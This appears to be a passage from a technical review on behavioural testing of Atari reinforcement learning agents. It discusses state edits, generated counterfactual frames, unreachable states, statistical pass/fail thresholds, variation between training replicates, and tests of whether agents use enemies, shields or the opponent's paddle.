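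Their scheme has no name for an edit that deliberately changes one concept and leaves the others alone, though many behavioural tests need such edits. LazyEnemy, for example, breaks the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle on purpose. State access lets the tester list every value that differs between $s$ and $s'$ and look for unwanted changes, but it does not prevent fat-hand edits.

### Images from a generative model

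A neural network can also produce the altered image. In *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), Olson, Neal and colleagues start from a real frame where the agent chooses action $a$ and ask how the frame would have to change for the agent to choose $a'$ instead. The review *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits them with the first method for generating such images for reinforcement learning agents.

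Their system first compresses the frame into 16 numbers, which its training strips as far as possible of information about the agent's choice of action. It then takes $z_0$, a compressed version of the agent's internal response to the frame, and searches for the nearest point at which the agent would prefer $a'$:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the agent preferring } a' \text{ at } z.$$

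Finally, a generator draws a new frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities that belong to $z^*$.

The generator was trained on frames of real games, but its images can break the games' rules. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, it produced a scene with two player submarines, although no training frame contained two. Small objects such as the shots in Space Invaders sometimes disappeared. Thirty people who were not experts in machine learning rated the realism of Space Invaders images from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97 and generated ones 4.00. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 30 raters this does not establish that the images were equally realistic.

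Unrealistic images can still be useful. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) asked people to tell a normal Space Invaders agent from a flawed one that could not see its own ship. The two agents had almost the same average score. Of 30 participants, 57% correctly identified the flawed agent after watching videos, and 90% did so after also studying generated images. A second group of 30 saw real frames instead. For each scene, the program searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent acted differently, and picked the one closest to the scene in the agent's internal representation. These frames obeyed the rules of the game but often looked quite different from the original scene, with many enemies added or missing. This group's share of correct answers fell from 63% to 47%,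 a change that could be due to chance.

Neither method reliably produced images that were both close to the original scene and faithful to the game. A state edit can produce such images because it starts from the exact scene and the game draws the result. However, the tester still has to decide what to change, and the generative search can help with that. A tester could form a suspicion from a generated image, then test it by recreating the scene in the game.

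The image alone cannot replace that test. The search guarantees that the agent prefers $a'$ at the internal point $z^*$, but the agent might not choose $a'$ if it received the drawn frame. The generator also draws only one frame, while the agent takes four as input. The picture has no game state behind it, so nobody can continue the game from a scene with two submarines. Olson and colleagues therefore claim to explain only single choices, not the long-term effects of a policy.

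### When a painted picture is enough

Atrey and colleagues' first Breakout study moved the bricks, ball and paddle. They concede that a tester could have made all of these edits by manipulating pixels, though it would have been more tedious. A policy responds to what it receives, so if a painted image matches $O(s'_t)$ pixel for pixel, the agent's action probabilities are the same as in $s'_t$. A tester therefore does not need access to the state to find out which action an agent chooses in a given scene, or which parts of the image its network is sensitive to.

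Changing the game state is necessary when a test measures what happens next in the game. For example, testing whether an agent can clear the last brick within four minutes requires a game state with only one brick left.

Repainting every frame can replace a change to the game state only if the game's rules ignore the painted feature. In Freeway, cars knock the chicken back whatever their colour, so painting them black in every frame works as well as changing the colour values in memory. Repainting fails for LazyEnemy in Pong. The tester could paint the opponent's paddle in a frozen position, but the real paddle would keep following the ball, and the agent's shots would appear to bounce off empty space. To correct this, the tester would have to calculate where the ball should have gone, whether the opponent should have missed it and what the score should be, which amounts to writing a new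 version of Pong.

### States that could never occur in play

State edits invite an objection of their own. If no sequence of moves could lead to the edited state, the agent has never had a chance to learn about it, and its failure may reflect only the strangeness of the situation. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supply the vocabulary for discussing this. They divide the states of a game as follows:

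- *On-policy* states, $S_{\text{on}}$, are those the agent meets with more than some small probability $\alpha$ when it follows its own policy from a normal start.
- *Off-policy* states are those that some other policy would meet with more than that probability, but this agent does not. With $S_{\text{reachable}}$ for everything that any policy could meet, $S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on}}$.
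- *Unreachable* states are the rest, $S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$.

The full set $S$ contains only states for which the game's rules define what happens next. A screen of random pixels is not a state, so it does not count as an unreachable one. In one of Witty and colleagues' illustrations, an agent crosses a grid from a fixed start and has to move one column to the right at every step. It can never get to the upper left corner, but an agent placed there could still walk to the goal.

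They tested the distinction in Amidar, where the player earns points by covering the lines of a maze while five enemies patrol it. They wrote Intervenidar, a version of the game with an editable state, and trained deep Q-networks in it. They created off-policy states by letting the agent take over from human players or other trained agents, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions. They created unreachable states by changing the board before play began. For example, they marked one to four lines as already covered, which cannot happen in a real game before the player has moved.

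In one example, marking a single line as covered brought the level closer to completion but cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude. The agent failed worst when lines were marked as covered or the player started at a random position. It mostly stood still and often lost the game without covering a single line. It also overestimated its future reward in both off-policy states, which are reachable but unfamiliar, and unreachable ones. Its errors were larger and its games shorter in the unreachable states, which partly supports the objection because it suggests these states are harder for the agent.

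To find out whether the edited games were simply too difficult, Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent on each type of edit. Its reward, as a percentage of what the standard agent earned in the normal game, was:

| Edit before play begins | Benchmark agent's reward |
|---|---|
| One extra line in the maze | 94% |
| Player starts in a random place | 90% |
| One to four lines already covered | 77% |
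| One enemy moved along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

With training, the same kind of network can earn most of the normal reward from random starting positions or with some lines already covered, so the game was still playable in the conditions where the standard agent collapsed. The low figure in the last row is odd, since fewer enemies should make Amidar easier. It may reflect a failed training run, but either way that edit has no useful benchmark.

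Agents can also improve on the edited boards without practising on them. Witty and colleagues trained an agent that took 50 random actions at the start of every training game. Random actions lead only to reachable states, but this agent earned almost twice the standard agent's reward on the unreachable boards. *Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation. An agent that trains only on the states along its best route can learn to associate its actions with accidental features, such as a background colour that happens to coincide with moving down. Training on more reachable states breaks these associations, so the agent copes better even with colours it could never have encountered. This suggests that failures in unreachable states are not inevitable and may result from narrow training.

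Whether such a failure matters depends on what is claimed about the agent. An agent that fails when one line is already covered may still score well in ordinary Amidar, but the failure is evidence against the claim that it has learned to seek out uncovered lines, because the board still has plenty of them. The task must also remain possible. When Tosch and colleagues launched Breakout's ball exactly horizontally, it bounced from wall to wall forever without reaching the bricks or the paddle, so any agent would have scored zero.

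Unreachable states are also useful to an outside evaluator who has no record of the agent's training, because the agent cannot have visited them. It may have visited any off-policy state during training, so success there could be due to memory. If the claim concerns only situations that can arise in play, though, off-policy states can test it without raising the objection to unreachable states.

### Old frames and memory after an edit

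An edit to the game state does not reach everything that influences the agent's next action. Most Atari agents receive the last four frames together. If a tester edits the state in the middle of a game, the agent's next input is

$$\big(O(s_{t-3}),\; O(s_{t-2}),\; O(s_{t-1}),\; O(s'_t)\big).$$

In the agent's first input after the edit, three of the four frames still show the old scene. If the tester has moved Breakout's ball across the screen, the frames together show a ball travelling at an impossible speed, and the agent may react to that apparent speed rather than to the ball's new position. The next two inputs also mix old and new frames, and the fourth contains only new ones. In a fast game, three bad decisions can lose the ball.

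Witty and colleagues avoided the problem by making all their changes before play began. A tester who has to edit mid-game can let the game run for a few steps before the agent takes over, but the ball will then have moved from the chosen position. Filling the input with four copies of the new frame keeps the position but makes the ball appear to stand still. With either method, the runs from the unchanged state need the same treatment, so that comparing the two sets of runs cancels at least part of the disturbance.

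Agents with a recurrent memory, a set of internal values that the network carries from one step to the next, can retain information about the old scene for much longer. In another maze, Déletang and colleagues showed agents a grass or sand tile at the start that indicated which end held the reward. The agents could see only one tile in each direction, so the cue was soon out of sight. An agent with a recurrent memory and one without both reached the correct end in almost every ordinary run. When the experimenters pushed each agent to the opposite side of the corridor partway along, the agent with the memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the agent without it, the probability fell to 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other. That agent had been following the wall on the side that the cue indicated, using its position as a substitute for memory.

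The push worked as a test because the experimenters wanted to know where the agent kept its information. But because that information persists, it can mislead a tester who is asking something else. If the experimenters had changed the cue after the first agent passed it, the agent would probably have gone to the end that the old cue indicated, and they might have concluded that it ignored cues. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated edits are particularly unsuitable for recurrent agents, since the memory can carry traces of each edit into the next trial. Clearing the memory between trials prevents this. Clearing it at the moment of a mid-game edit also deletes everything the agent would normally remember by then, so it is safer to edit the state before the first step whenever the test allows it.

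## Turning a claim about play into a pass or fail result

The most widely repeated claim about how an Atari agent plays comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which built DQN and in 2015 reported the results of training it on 49 Atari games. *From Pixels to Actions*, a Google Research post about the work for general readers, describes the agent's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". According to the post, the agent learned in Breakout to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall first, so that the ball could bounce behind the bricks and knock them out from there. A ball trapped between the wall and the ceiling removes many bricks quickly, so a tunnel is worth a lot of points.

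A recording can show that the ball goes through a gap at the side, but not that the agent made the gap for that purpose, because an agent that always sends the ball to the same part of the wall will also make a hole there. Tosch and colleagues complained in 2019 that nobody could test the claim in the ALE, although other researchers had by then cited saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a network is most sensitive to, as evidence that agents enter a tunnelling mode.

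Foley and colleagues had already turned such talk into three requirements for a Breakout agent in 2018:

1. It can quickly remove any single brick that is left on its own.
2. It can hit the ball whatever the angle of the launch.
3. It quickly opens tunnels through the wall to get at the high reward behind it.

The two agents tested were both trained in Toybox with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm, at its default settings, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. Winning Breakout means clearing two identical walls worth 432 points each. In ordinary games the 10-million-step agent averaged 407 points, with a standard deviation of 86, and the 50-million-step agent averaged 777, with a standard deviation of 154. Judged by score, the first can nearly clear one wall and the second can clear most of both.

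All three tests used the limits described earlier: one life, one wall, four minutes of game time and 30 runs per condition. At the console's 60 frames per second, four minutes is 14,400 frames.

### Clearing the last brick

To test the first requirement, the tester deletes all the bricks but one. This board can occur in ordinary play, when a player loses the ball with one brick left and must serve again. A run passes if the agent removes the brick within the test's limits. Foley and colleagues repeated the test for every brick position. Breakout has six rows of 18 bricks, so there were 108 tests of 30 runs each, or 3,240 runs per agent.

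They reported the median number of steps each agent needed to remove each brick. For both agents, this ranged from about 20 steps for the easiest bricks to about 400 for the hardest, but the agent trained longer, for 50 million steps, removed many more of the bricks quickly.

An agent that can aim should hit a brick on the left about as easily as its mirror image on the right. Such a rule about how two results should compare is called a metamorphic relation, and testers can use it when they don't know what either result should be. Foley and colleagues looked for this left-right symmetry and found no obvious pattern, so they concluded that neither agent was particularly good at aiming at a last brick. They wondered whether the bricks that took longer to hit were those that had rarely been the last one left during training. They also mentioned that the agent may have memorised a sequence of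 actions, or may have learned only to keep the ball in play until it happens to hit the brick.

### Returning the ball from any angle

The second test changes the ball's launch angle and leaves the wall intact. Tosch and colleagues' 2019 version uses 72 launch angles, so 30 runs per angle come to 2,160 runs. Ordinary training games launch the ball at only a few of these angles. The researchers recorded how many points the agent scored with its one life.

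Both papers judge the agents favourably. Scores at each angle varied widely, but the best were high at almost every angle, including some the agents may never have encountered in training. Foley and colleagues describe the 50-million-step agent as much more robust than the other, though it had some trouble with vertical launches. Sometimes it repeatedly hit the ball with the exact centre of the paddle, keeping the ball in the exact centre of the board and making no progress.

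The horizontal launches are a fault in the test. Two of the 72 directions are horizontal, and a ball launched that way never reaches a brick or the paddle, so failing them is not evidence about the agent. A tester should leave them out or set a different criterion for them. Foley and colleagues also report the results inconsistently. They write that the 50-million-step agent completed the wall at least once from every starting angle, but on the same page they report that neither agent scored anything from a horizontal launch. The first claim presumably refers to the other angles. The 2019 paper repeats the horizontal result and drops the claim about every angle.

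Completing the wall at least once in 30 runs is also a very lenient standard. If an agent succeeds in a fraction $q$ of its runs, the chance of at least one success in 30 is $1 - (1-q)^{30}$. An agent that fails nine times out of ten therefore has a 96% chance of passing.

Points don't fit this requirement well, because it is about hitting the ball. A ball launched upwards can break a brick before the paddle has touched the ball, so an agent could score without meeting the requirement. The agent that bounced the ball vertically until time ran out met the requirement perfectly but scored badly. A tester with access to the game state could check directly whether the paddle returns the ball the first time it comes down, and end the run there.

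### Finishing a tunnel

To test the tunnelling claim, the researchers gave the agent a tunnel that was complete except for one brick. For every brick in the wall, they deleted the other five in its column, left the remaining columns intact and counted the steps until the agent removed that brick. An agent that understands the value of a tunnel should finish one quickly wherever it is.

Foley and colleagues concluded that neither agent met the third requirement and that both were only good at making one specific tunnel. The median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on where the column was. The 10-million-step agent tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and the 50-million-step agent sent it to the centre. In the 2019 results, an agent with 50 million steps of training cleared one central column very quickly. The column to its left and some bricks in the upper left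 took a little longer, and the rest all took about the same time. The researchers watched the games and found that the agents hit the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like.

Only 18 of these 108 boards could occur in play. The ball removes bricks from below, so when the neighbouring columns are intact, the last brick left in a column must be the one in the top row. The unreachable boards don't explain the agents' failure, though, because their preference depended on the column and so affected the reachable boards too.

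The result's implications for DQN are less clear, because the tested agents learned with a different algorithm and in a rewritten game. The requirement is also stronger than the original claim, which was only that DQN dug a tunnel "at one end" of the wall. An agent that digs the same tunnel in every game fits that description. For these PPO agents, the test rules out the more flattering reading that the agent looks at the wall, finds the best place for a tunnel and aims there.

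### Setting a threshold

A claim that an agent does something "quickly" needs a numerical threshold before it can be given a pass or fail result. Foley and colleagues gave no such threshold and drew their conclusions from coloured maps of the wall. They also wrote a paper on their acceptance-testing framework, but the Toybox repository lists it as non-public, with a draft available on request.

To reach a pass or fail result, the tester should set two thresholds before running the agent. The first is for a single run, such as "the agent removes the brick within 200 steps", and the second is for the agent as a whole, such as "it does so in at least 80% of runs". The second threshold applies to the agent's true pass rate $p$, the share of runs it would pass if the number of runs were unlimited. The tester can only estimate $p$.

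Suppose an agent passes 24 of 30 runs. The observed rate is $\hat p = 0.8$, but an agent whose true rate is somewhat higher or lower could easily produce the same count. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true rates are compatible with the result. For $n$ runs it extends from the lower to the upper value of

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

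with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 30$, the centre is 0.766 and the distance to either end is 0.139, so the interval runs from about 63% to 90%.

The agent passes if the threshold is 50%, because the whole interval lies above it, and fails if the threshold is 95%, because the whole interval lies below it. A threshold of 80% falls inside the interval, so the tester has to run more trials or report the result as inconclusive. With 240 passes in 300 trials, the interval would shrink to between 75% and 84%.

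Thirty runs are enough to expose a weak agent but not enough to certify a very reliable one:

| Passes in 30 runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 24 | 63% to 90% |
| 27 | 74% to 97% |
| 29 | 83% to 99% |
| 30 | 89% to 100% |

In 30 runs, an agent needs at least 29 passes to show that its true success rate is above 80%, and even 30 passes aren't enough to show 90%. When every run succeeds, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is $n/(n+z^2)$, where $n$ is the number of runs and $z = 1.96$. Showing a rate of at least 95% therefore takes 73 successes in a row, and 99% takes 381.

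The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the agent always picks its highest-rated action and the game contains no chance, 30 runs from one state will be identical. PPO agents normally choose their actions with some randomness, and Toybox's Breakout also has chance elements, so the assumption is reasonable here. In a deterministic set-up, the tester would have to vary something irrelevant to the requirement, such as the exact starting position of the paddle.

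### Comparing with a player that has no skill

A pass rate of 80% is impressive only if an unskilled player would do much worse. Neither Toybox paper reports how an agent that moves at random performs in the Breakout tests.

Random play is the natural baseline for the launch test, which checks whether the agent can return the ball at all. It is too weak for the single-brick tests, because a random player soon loses the ball and almost any trained agent would beat it, including one that never aims. A better baseline for testing aim is a script that only keeps the ball in play. In Toybox, this takes a few lines of code to read the ball's horizontal position and move the paddle under it. If the trained agent removes last bricks no faster than this script, the result supports Foley and colleagues' suspicion that the agent has only learned to survive.

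The baseline also shows how hard each test is. In the tunnel test, the brick in the bottom row is exposed, while the one in the top row sits at the end of a shaft one brick wide, which the ball has to enter at a steep angle. A limit of 200 steps might be easy to meet for the bottom brick and nearly impossible for the top one. Setting the threshold relative to the script's performance on the same board largely corrects for this difference.

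### Failed runs and the median

Foley and colleagues summarised the 30 runs for each brick by the median number of steps, but they do not explain how they counted runs in which the agent never removed the brick. The choice can reverse a result. Imagine an agent that removes the brick after 20 steps in 14 of its runs, and loses the ball after 60 steps in the other 16:

- If the tester leaves out the failed runs, the median is 20 steps and the agent looks excellent.
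- If the tester enters the step at which each run ended, whatever the reason, the median is 60 steps. An agent could improve this figure by losing the ball sooner.
- If the tester counts a failed run as longer than any successful one, there is no finite median, because the agent fails more often than it succeeds.

The last rule is the safest, since a failure can never improve the result. It works well with the quantity that Foley and colleagues plotted, the reciprocal of the median, which would be zero for such a brick. But the median can stay the same even when many runs fail. If the same agent had succeeded in 16 runs and failed in 14, its median would be 20 steps, the same as if it had never failed, so the tester has to report the pass rate as well.

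Judging by the published figures, the researchers may have used some such convention. The slowest median was 400 steps for both agents in both brick tests, but four minutes of play would give an agent 3,600 steps even if it acted only on every fourth frame. So 400 may be a cap they put on the data or the colour scale, and the agent may usually have failed to remove some of the reddest bricks.

Counting lost balls and timeouts separately also helps. Both are failures under Foley and colleagues' rules, but they suggest different defects. An agent that loses the ball can't control it. The agent that bounced the ball up and down the centre timed out despite controlling it perfectly, because it made no use of that control.

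### One test for every brick

Some of the agent's apparent weak spots on a map of 108 bricks will be due to chance. Suppose an agent has a true pass rate of 80% for every brick. In 30 runs on any one brick, it has a 2.6% chance of passing 19 times or fewer, so about three of the 108 bricks would show a pass rate below 65%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni adjustment, which divides the permitted error among the tests. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, the tester allows each brick a chance of 0.05/108, or about 0.05%, which raises $z$ from 1.96 to about 3.5. The interval for 24 passes in 30 then widens to between 48% and 95%. Few bricks would stand out after this adjustment, so a tester who wants a verdict on each one needs far more than 30 runs per brick. Retesting only the suspicious bricks, using fresh data, requires fewer runs.

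Requiring a pass on every brick causes the opposite problem. An agent with a 99% chance of passing each of 108 independent tests has only a 34% chance of passing them all. The tester should decide beforehand how many failures are acceptable, or test one hypothesis about the whole wall, such as that the agent is faster in the centre than at the edges. That hypothesis needs only a single comparison, which uses all 3,240 runs and is closer to the question Foley and colleagues wanted to answer.

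### One agent or a training method

Everything so far concerns variation between the runs of one agent. Training replicates, which differ only in their random seed, also vary, and running the same agent more times can't measure that variation.

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, recorded both kinds of variation in ordinary games. They trained ten replicates with each of three algorithms on each of five Atari games and had every agent play 100 games after training. The score distributions took quite different forms:

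- In one case, all ten replicates had similar distributions. Anyone who sampled a few games from each might have thought the agents differed, but the variation was within each agent.
- The PPO agents in Breakout produced scores across nearly the whole range of the first wall. Their mean was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. If that error was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation was about 100 points, so the mean is a poor guide to any particular game.
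- In Q\*bert, a game of hopping around a pyramid, single agents trained with the algorithm A2C tended to score either low or high. The average of 2,425 points was among the scores they achieved least often.
- In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled the replicates.

For this reason, Clary and colleagues recommend reporting whole distributions for several seeds. They also warn against picking the best of several agents and reporting the score used to pick it. The same problem affects pass rates. If ten replicates all have a true pass rate of 80%, there is a 73% chance that the best of them passes at least 27 of 30 runs. A tester who selects that agent should run it again and report only the new runs.

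The two kinds of variation enter the uncertainty of a result separately. Let $p_j$ be the true pass rate of replicate $j$, and let these rates vary from seed to seed with variance $\sigma^2$. If a tester trains $m$ replicates and runs each one $n$ times, the variance of the average pass rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j(1-p_j)]}{mn}.$$

Extra runs of the same agent reduce only the second term. Suppose pass rates across replicates have a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Estimating the method's average pass rate from 30 runs of one agent then gives a standard error of 21 points. Running that agent 3,000 times reduces the error only to 20 points. Running ten agents 30 times each reduces it to 7 points.

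Pooling all the runs into one sample hides this. If the 240 passes in 300 runs came from ten replicates, each agent might pass about 80% of the time, or eight might always pass and two never pass. The Wilson interval is 75% to 84% in both cases, but in the second case the useful number is eight successful agents out of ten, which has an interval of 49% to 94%. Similarly, the Breakout agent that averaged below two points in Tosch and colleagues' evaluation was one of ten trained with the same algorithm, so a failure of that kind could affect anywhere from 2% to 40% of training runs.

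The evidence a tester needs therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This agent can clear the last brick | Many runs of this agent |
| This training method can produce an agent that fails | Many runs of one agent that fails |
| Agents trained this way usually pass | Several replicates, with many runs each |
| Longer training improves the result | Several replicates at each length of training |

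Foley and colleagues tested one agent at each of two training lengths. Their results are good evidence about those two agents, and they refute the idea that PPO always produces a Breakout agent that can finish any tunnel. They can't establish that longer training moves an agent's most frequent target from the right to the centre, since an agent trained with another seed might have targeted the left most often.

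Later work usually includes replicates, but only a few. When Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 altered versions of 17 Atari games, they used three replicates of each kind of agent and 30 runs of each replicate. Even if all three replicates pass a test, the interval for the share of replicates that would pass starts at 44%. Their broad finding, that scores drop on most of the altered games, is much more secure than a claim about one algorithm in one altered game would be, because it recurs across many games and several kinds of agent.

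### How far training replicates agree

Replicates can have the same pass rate and still play differently. *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Avery, Kenney and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure of this. A training method has high *interventional robustness* if the agents it produces choose similar actions in edited game states, despite incidental differences such as the random seed. It is a property of the method, so calculating it requires more than one agent.

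They measured it in Toybox for eight learning algorithms as follows:

1. They trained eleven agents that differed only in their seed.
2. They let one of them play and drew 30 states at random from its game.
3. They applied a set of edits to each state, one at a time. Breakout had 39, such as a wider paddle, a faster paddle or a missing row or column of bricks. Amidar had 70 and Space Invaders 88.
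4. In each resulting state, they took one action from each of the other ten agents and compared the actions. For agents that choose with some randomness, they repeated this 30 times and averaged the results.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far several probability distributions differ. With one action per agent it takes a simple form. If $q(a)$ is the share of the $N$ agents that chose action $a$, then

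$$R = 1 - \frac{H(q)}{\log_2 N}, \qquad H(q) = -\sum_a q(a)\log_2 q(a).$$

If all ten agents choose the same action, $R$ is 1. If five go left and five go right, $H(q)$ is 1 bit and $R$ is 0.70.

Raw values of $R$ are easy to misread because the lowest possible value depends on how many actions the game has. Ten agents that pick uniformly at random from Breakout's four actions would have an average $R$ of about 0.47. The last row of the table gives this chance level for each game, calculated from the formula. The other rows give Avery and colleagues' average $R$ over the edited states for five of the eight algorithms, after 10 million frames of training. VQN and VSARSA are basic value-learning methods, and Rainbow is an improved version of DQN.

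| Algorithm | Breakout | Space Invaders | Amidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Rainbow | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| VQN | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| VSARSA | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Agents choosing at random | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The DQN agents were among the best at Space Invaders, yet in edited states they agreed with one another about as much as random players would. VQN and VSARSA agreed most and scored worst. Avery and colleagues conclude that high scores do not imply high robustness, and that the best-scoring algorithms are typically less robust than those with middling scores. Rainbow was an exception in Space Invaders, with fairly good scores and fairly high agreement. More training didn't steadily increase agreement. DQN's $R$ was almost exactly 1 in all three games after only 50,000 frames, because agents that had learned almost nothing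 all repeated the same default action, and $R$ fell as they learned to play.

Much of the disagreement between replicates was already present in the original states, and editing the state did not always increase it. DQN's agreement in Amidar rose from 0.33 in the original states to 0.58 in the edited ones, while A2C's in Breakout fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

Low values of $R$ are hard to interpret for algorithms like PPO, whose agents choose actions with some randomness. Ten identical copies of an agent that gives two actions similar probabilities would often choose differently, and $R$ would count this as disagreement between replicates. $R$ also compares single actions, so it could count two agents as disagreeing when they follow the same plan but move the paddle at slightly different moments. Avery and colleagues find it implausible that agents would share a strategy but differ in their actions,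 but they left this question for future work.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem with the identical copies by comparing complete action probabilities. For a training method $\mathcal{M}$, they define

$$\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(i)}, \pi^{(j)} \sim \mathcal{M}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[D\big(\pi^{(i)}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi^{(j)}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]\Big],$$

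where $\pi^{(i)}$ and $\pi^{(j)}$ are the policies from two independent training runs, $D$ measures how far their action probabilities differ, and $\mu$ is the mix of states that the method's own agents visit. Identical policies give zero, however random they are.

They also propose a training method that keeps replicates closer together. It trains two value estimates and makes the policy more random in states where the estimates differ, which keeps each run from settling early on an idiosyncratic choice. On 18 simulated control tasks, the method reduced the divergence between replicates by up to two orders of magnitude and roughly halved the variance of their scores, but modestly increased training time.

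$\mathcal{V}$ can't substitute for Avery and colleagues' measure, because $\mu$ covers only the states that agents reach by themselves. Replicates could agree in all of those states and still differ on a board with one brick left. Neither measure can replace a pass criterion. Hussing and colleagues point out that a method whose agents all do the same thing regardless of the situation would be perfectly consistent, and the untrained DQN agents came close to doing this. To find out whether a training method produces agents that can finish a tunnel, the tester still has to test each replicate on the wall and count how often it succeeds.

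## Tests of which game objects an agent responds to

A tester can test whether an agent uses a particular object by changing only that object and seeing whether the agent plays differently. The tester might move the object, remove it or reprogram its behaviour. Beforehand, the tester needs to decide how an agent that uses the object should react. For example, an agent that avoids enemies should turn away from one in its path, and an agent that collects coins should go wherever the coin is.

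Researchers have tested how agents respond to the enemies in Amidar, the shields in Space Invaders, the opponent in Pong and the coin in the newer game CoinRun. The agents rarely reacted as a human player would. The reasons differed between games, and researchers usually needed a second test to find them.

### Enemies in Amidar

A high score in Amidar suggests that the agent has learned to avoid the enemies that patrol the maze. In 2019 Tosch and colleagues tested this by making the enemies "gang up" on the player. The enemies started close to the player, so an agent that watches them would have to react at once.

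The original enemies, which appear to follow fixed loops stored in a table, would undo this edit. If $x_t$ is an enemy's position, $T$ the table and $k_t$ a counter that returns to the start at the end of the loop, the rule is

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + 1, \qquad x_{t+1} = T[k_{t+1}].$$

The new position doesn't depend on $x_t$, so overwriting $x_t$ has no lasting effect. Changing the counter would have a lasting effect, but it would only move the enemy to another point on the same loop. An enemy that moves from its current position follows a rule like $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, d_t)$, where $d_t$ is its direction, so a new starting position affects every later step.

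Tosch and colleagues therefore ran the test with all four of Toybox's rules for enemy movement. These ranged from following the table used in the agent's training to chasing the player on sight. With each rule, they started the enemies either far from the player, as usual, or close. They repeated all of these tests without the jump button, which lets the player get past enemies. This gave 16 conditions for a single agent trained with A2C.

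When the enemies started far away, the agent made easy progress at first with every rule, then had fewer chances to score as they closed in. It also did surprisingly well when they started close. The researchers examined its play and found that it was using up its jumps at the beginning of the game. Without the jump button, it did about as well as before against enemies that started far away, but died quickly against close ones with every rule except the table. The equation predicts this exception, because the table immediately returned the close enemies to their usual loops.

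The agent had survived by jumping, not by choosing a safe route. It isn't clear whether it jumped because enemies were near or jumped at the start of every game. A tester could find out by comparing when it jumps in games with nearby enemies and in games with distant ones.

Tosch and colleagues concluded that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies. The agent may not have learned even the paths. Toybox's Amidar has no randomness when the enemies follow the table, so an agent could learn a route that happens to be safe without using any information about the enemies. The test may also have been too hard, since five enemies closing in from the first step might catch any player who can't jump. Training a second agent against nearby, chasing enemies would show whether survival is possible, much as Witty and colleagues' benchmark agents did for their edits.

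The researchers also ranked 30 agents with each movement rule, but only with distant enemies and a working jump button. The ranking therefore doesn't show how many agents depended on jumping.

### Shields in Space Invaders

In their Space Invaders test, Tosch and colleagues removed two of the three shields that protect the player from the aliens' shots. An agent that used the shields should have spent more time under the remaining one. They ran the test once with each shield as the one left, and also ran the game with all three shields and with none. They compared the agent's horizontal positions and scores across these versions.

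The agent didn't appear to change its preferred positions in any of these conditions. The simplest explanation is that the shields didn't affect where it stood. The game without shields supports this, because even an agent that treated all three shields as interchangeable should have reacted when they all disappeared.

Even random play does fairly well in Toybox's version of the game, so training gives an agent little reason to learn to use shelter. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent was unable to learn to take cover. It would be more informative in a version where a player without cover soon dies.

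The measurement could also have missed a reaction, because total time at each position doesn't show when the agent was there. An agent could start dodging individual shots and still produce the same totals. A scripted player that hides under the nearest shield would be a useful check. If removing shields clearly changed the script's recorded positions but not the agent's, that would show the test can at least detect this kind of hiding. The tester should also decide in advance how small a change in position counts as no change, because a few runs can fail to reveal a moderate effect.

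Newer results from the original Atari game show that shields can affect an agent's score. When Blüml and colleagues moved the shields three pixels to the right, a DQN agent's typical score fell from 4,173 to 475, while a PPO agent's fell only from 1,406 to 1,158, with overlapping confidence intervals. This is consistent with the 2019 result. An agent that has learned to stand in fixed places, regardless of where the shields are, could score worse if they move, because it won't adjust its position.

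### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The suspicion that Pong agents watch the opponent's paddle goes back at least to *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), which describes experiments with a custom version of the game. One opponent always followed the ball, while another followed it only when it approached and otherwise moved at random. Agents trained against the first opponent appeared to find much better policies, often reaching 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. The paper attributes this to the agents using the paddle as an additional indicator of the ball's position, and says they would probably generalise poorly.

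Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the same shortcut in Atari's Pong. Their agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of objects, calculate relations between them such as distance, and choose an action with a human-readable decision tree. In Pong, the tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

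The researchers then let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996 between them. They suggest that agents might rely more on the paddle than on the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. This explanation seems to fit agents that learn from images better than it fits SCoBots, whose object positions came from the emulator's memory.

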